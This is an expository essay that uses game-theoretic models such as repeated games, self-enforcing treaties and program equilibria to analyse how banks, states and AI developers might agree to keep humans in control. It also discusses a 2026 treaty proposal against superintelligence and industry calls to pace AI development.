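In the original dilemma, each bank cedes control because nothing it does today affects how its rival will treat it tomorrow. Real banks face the same rivals for decades, as do most states and AI developers. If breaking an agreement to keep people in charge would end the agreement, a bank may keep its loan officers even if no court or regulator forces it to.

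### How long can a breach stay hidden?

In the dilemma, each bank gets 3 a year if both keep control and 1 if both cede it. A bank that cedes alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Suppose the banks agree to keep control, and both will cede for good as soon as either discovers a breach. A breach stays hidden for m years, because a bank that loses customers can't tell at first whether its rival has dismissed its staff or just advertised better. Each bank discounts a payoff t years away by a factor of δ^t.

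A bank that breaks the deal gains 1 a year while the breach is hidden and loses 2 a year from then on. The hidden years carry a share 1 − δ^m of the total weight of all years, and the later years carry δ^m. Keeping the deal is therefore the best choice if 2δ^m is at least 1 − δ^m, which means

**δ^m ≥ 1/3.**

At δ = 0.9, the deal holds even if a breach stays hidden for ten years. At δ = 0.7, which might describe a manager who expects to leave soon, it holds only if a breach stays hidden for no more than three years.

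Permanent punishment is risky if monitors make mistakes. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, the deal is more likely than not to collapse within 14 years. A milder punishment can be enough to deter breaches. If breaches are detected after one year and δ is 0.9, a breach raises a bank's payoff by 1, while a single year in which both banks cede control lowers its payoff by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. After that year, the banks can return to the deal. A fine of the same size would also work, and nobody would have to dismiss and rehire staff.

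Punishment can't deter a breach that is likely enough to win the game for good. Suppose a developer that secretly races has a probability x of getting so far ahead that nobody can ever punish it, and so keeps getting 4. Keeping the deal now requires (1 − x)δ^m to be at least 1/3. With δ = 0.9 and detection after five years, the deal survives only if x is below 44%. If x is above two thirds, the deal fails however patient the developer is. This is one reason repetition may help banks, whose customers can come back, more than states racing for a decisive weapon.

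Repeated play can make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because ceding control every year is still an equilibrium. Under the *folk theorem*, patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit it to. For the banks, that means any feasible average above 1. At δ = 0.9, keeping control in only one year out of ten is also an equilibrium, with an average payoff of 1.2. If the banks had harsher punishments, such as shutting a rival out of the payment system, they could even enforce an agreement to cede control in a market where each would rather keep it.

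### Agreements that members want to keep

No court can force a state to obey a treaty it has left. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett therefore asked which treaties states would join and obey out of self-interest. He found that a treaty tends to attract many members only when it achieves little more than they would have achieved without it.

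Suppose ten states can each limit how far their institutions hand decisions to AI. Each limit lowers the adopting state's payoff by 3.5 and raises every state's payoff by 1, including its own. If all ten adopt limits, each gains 6.5, but the only stable treaty has four members. Each member gains 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, while the six outsiders each gain 4. An outsider that joined would gain only 1.5, so none joins. No member leaves either, because the remaining three would each lose 0.5 by keeping their limits, so they would drop them and every state would gain 0.

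A *minimum-participation clause*, under which a treaty takes effect only after a certain number of states have joined, solves the problem only if states would keep to it after one of them refused. If the number is ten and the clause holds, each state gets 6.5 by joining and 0 by refusing. But if one state refuses for good, the other nine would still gain 5.5 each by changing the clause and going ahead. A state that foresees this will hold out for a payoff of 9.

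The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined such a clause with a penalty for staying out. It took effect only after at least eleven members with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and members had to stop trading in the chemicals with outsiders. In the ten-state example, suppose an outsider loses 0.5 for every member that refuses to trade with it. A state then does better by joining once more than five others have. A clause that requires seven members makes it safe to sign, and no member gains by leaving once the treaty is in force. The trade ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. The global minimum tax also makes staying out less attractive.

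Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Some producers did cheat, and emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, rose after 2012. Scientists reported the rise in 2018, others traced much of it to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had dropped again. The breach had stayed hidden for about six years, which would be short enough in the banks' game at δ = 0.9 but not at 0.7. However, an agreement about AI would have to overcome stronger temptations to cheat. A few large companies made most of the chemicals covered by the Protocol and could sell substitutes, and no country could hope to dominate the others by secretly making refrigerants.

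Small groups can sometimes cooperate without a treaty. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations. Where these arrangements lasted, everyone knew who could use the resource, and the users helped to make the rules. Monitors answered to the users, who could settle disputes easily. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and the government let the users organise themselves.

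Ten hospitals in one region that wanted to keep doctors in charge of treatment could meet most of these conditions. They know each other, and staff who move between them would notice a breach. AI developers meet fewer of the conditions, because a newcomer with enough chips can start competing without anyone's permission.

### Programs that help institutions commit

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how players can cooperate by submitting programs that read each other's code before acting. Suppose a bank's program keeps control if the other bank's program is an exact copy of it, and cedes control otherwise. If both banks submit this program, each gets 3. A bank that submits any other program gets at most 1, because the other bank's program detects the difference before either acts and cedes control.

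This solution is fragile because a single extra space makes two programs different. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) offers a sturdier version. With a small probability, say 5%, the program keeps control. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that keeps control without simulating further, so both keep control. Against this program, one that always cedes gets 4 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.15.

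For this to work, each bank must know that the program it reads is the one that will decide. That is realistic for a few lines of code, but reading the billions of numbers inside a large AI model doesn't reveal how it will behave. The banks must also be unable to overrule their programs, so they would hand over one decision, whether to break the agreement, to keep the others. As with repeated play, many other outcomes are possible, including worse ones.

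AI might also make agreements easier to negotiate. If 101 institutions each harm the others a little, negotiating in pairs would take 5,050 conversations. AI agents could hold all of them in an afternoon, draft the terms and later watch for breaches. But easier negotiation doesn't remove the incentive to bluff. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without outside money. An institution could also still stay out of the agreement and benefit from everyone else's restraint.

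### A treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for stopping the race between developers comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which they presented at that year's conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

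The coalition would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for several models that were already public in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A cheat who ran 16 such chips elsewhere at half their top speed would need about two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations.

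The coalition would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, developers could match today's banned models with training runs small enough to need no approval. Inspectors would enforce the research restrictions by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. This is more feasible than it sounds because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

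Monitoring can expose a secret breach, but it can't stop a state from openly leaving the treaty. The coalition would respond with sanctions and export controls, and might go further and disrupt the state's projects. Because the treaty lets existing chips keep running, the state might build superintelligence before the others could react. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them could extend the *breakout time*, the time the state would need to build superintelligence after leaving, to a decade or more, but it would also end many harmless uses of chips. In the detection formula, inspections reduce m, while scrapping chips reduces x.

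Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty would have drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They argue that the present course carries a greater risk of abuse too, because perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling the most powerful technology. They accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

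The treaty may also come too late. It aims to stop development before AI can automate AI research, and Scher and colleagues say that once such systems exist, governments would have to control their use as well as their training. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was already speeding up progress. And although the treaty addresses the race to superintelligence, it does little about institutions that cede control to the AI they already have. It deliberately leaves existing AI available, so banks could go on replacing their loan officers.

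### The developers' proposals in 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They did not ask for a pause. More than 1,200 people had signed a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the number eventually reached 1,386. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

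Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma". But John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he signed the statement because it helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed, a reason that fits a coordination game better. If each developer wanted to slow down as long as the others did, and was held back only by doubt that they would, a public list of signatories could change what they do.

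In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to this at once. He called this access the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Developers in democracies would then agree on common limits, and governments would seek an agreement with countries such as China.

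*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that as an experiment it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better ones.

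Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

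| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training of one model starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks for automated AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for automated AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all office work | 126 days for superintelligence, with a 60-day wait |

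The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while a new one is delayed. Both sets of estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so their agreement only weakly confirms them. But even the longest estimated delay is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so it would require an international deal.

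### What support for a slowdown proves

Other leaders spoke out on the same day as Amodei. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. In September, Altman had agreed with Amodei's first essay within hours, and Hassabis and Musk had backed its direction. The companies then signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but eleven weeks after that first essay there were still no new laws.

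If these leaders mean what they say, they would rather see everyone slow down than everyone race. Like Hassabis's earlier answer about a pause, this preference fits a prisoner's dilemma as well as a coordination game. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure everyone complies, which suggests he expects some developers to race even if their rivals slow down. We can't tell from this which ones, and a single one would be enough to make a law necessary.

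A developer also risks little by supporting a law that is unlikely to pass. Suppose it would lose 10 from strict regulation but gain 1 in reputation by calling for it. If it thinks its support has only a 5% chance of bringing about the law, its expected loss is 0.5, which is less than the gain of 1, so it supports the law.

Costly action is better evidence, but Anthropic's delay may not have cost it much. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, and Anthropic may still lose customers over the delay. But postponing dangerous capabilities by days is weak evidence of what the company would do if restraint threatened its lead.

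Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. This is a reason to doubt his support for a slowdown, because the leader stays in front if everyone slows down equally. Support from developers who are behind is more informative, because they would give up a chance to catch up.

According to VandeHei and Allen, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, goes further and calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large developers can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more revenue than start-ups can. For illustration, an audit that costs $20 million a year would take 0.04% of a large developer's $50 billion revenue, but 20% of a start-up's $100 million.

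Sacks could be right about the effect on start-ups even if the developers really are trapped in a dangerous race, since a rule can free the leaders from that race and also protect them from newcomers. Lawmakers could reduce that protection by exempting small developers whose models are far from the frontier. Safety advocates object that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

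Amodei's own explanation of why a company can act alone is a "race to the top", which doesn't depend on agreements or punishment. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and Amodei writes that those companies then become much more interested in it. In the banks' dilemma, ceding control adds 1 to a bank's payoff, so keeping control becomes the dominant strategy if it brings better recruits and loyal customers worth more than 1. This can work only for practices that outsiders can see, and only while following them lowers the payoff by less than the recruits and customers raise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that to lead by example, Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence, which makes others race too.

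### Matching the remedy to the cause

A remedy that works in one of these games can fail in another.

| Why institutions don't take control back | What could help | What wouldn't be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ceding is dominant | A tax, a binding rule, or punishment backed by fast detection | Promises |
| Each waits for the others | Assurance that enough others will switch | One institution's hopes |
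| Nobody can do the work any more | A reserve of people who still practise it | The legal right to overrule AI |
| The institutions like the result and others suffer | More power for the people harmed | Closer cooperation among institutions |

When ceding control is the dominant strategy, a binding rule can have the same effect as a tax on automation. Liability also helps. Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that new AI laws should not weaken companies' existing liability, but he thinks liability is not enough on its own.

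In a coordination game, a temporary guarantee may be enough to get both sides to keep control. Two banks might each get 5 if both keep control but 3 by ceding it. They could sign a pledge that binds them only if both sign. A bank that signs gets 5 if the other signs too and still gets 3 if it doesn't, so signing can't leave it worse off. Once both have brought back their loan officers, neither gains by leaving, so nobody has to enforce the pledge.

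If the banks mistake a prisoner's dilemma for the other game, a bank that trusts an unenforced promise gets 0. A binding rule would work in both games, so it seems safer when nobody knows the payoffs. But if ceding control would leave everyone better off, a binding rule would prevent that improvement, while a pledge would not, because banks would have no reason to sign it.

Neither a rule nor a pledge can restore human decisions if nobody knows how to make them, but a small reserve of skilled people can train many replacements within a few years. Suppose a bank needs 100 loan officers, and each experienced officer can train two recruits a year, who can then train others. With ten officers left, the bank has 90 after two years and more than enough after three. With only one left, it needs five years, and with none, it has to find teachers elsewhere.

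The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, the skill of finding a ship's position from the stars, in the late 1990s because satellites did it better. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites. The Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it and could help. Banks would probably keep too small a reserve of human skill, just as they would train too few people, unless a regulator required a minimum or the banks shared the cost.

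### When cooperation is the danger

Detecting breaches quickly and caring about the future help banks keep an agreement about loan officers, but would also help them keep a cartel that fixes prices. An agreement between developers to slow down limits what they offer customers, and competition law exists to prevent such limits. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. A government could lower the risk by setting the limits itself, publishing them and keeping prices out of the talks.

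Coordination can also concentrate power. *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a statement by OpenAI's Altman and Brockman, calls for limits on superintelligence but also says that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Mergers between developers would make an agreement easier but leave fewer people in charge. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would at first be the only members of its governing council. A council strong enough to stop every other state from building dangerous AI could use that strength for other purposes, and states outside it could do little to correct it.

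One safeguard is to make such powers expire, but a fixed end date would undermine the agreement. In the last year, nobody has a future deal to lose, so everyone breaks the agreement. Expecting this, they also break it the year before, and so on back to the start. Regular votes on renewal avoid this problem as long as nobody knows which vote will be the last, but they leave less time to catch a breach. If δ is 0.9 and the agreement has an 80% chance of renewal each year, the effective weight on next year falls to 0.72. Cheating then becomes worthwhile if a breach can stay hidden for more than three years, rather than more than ten.
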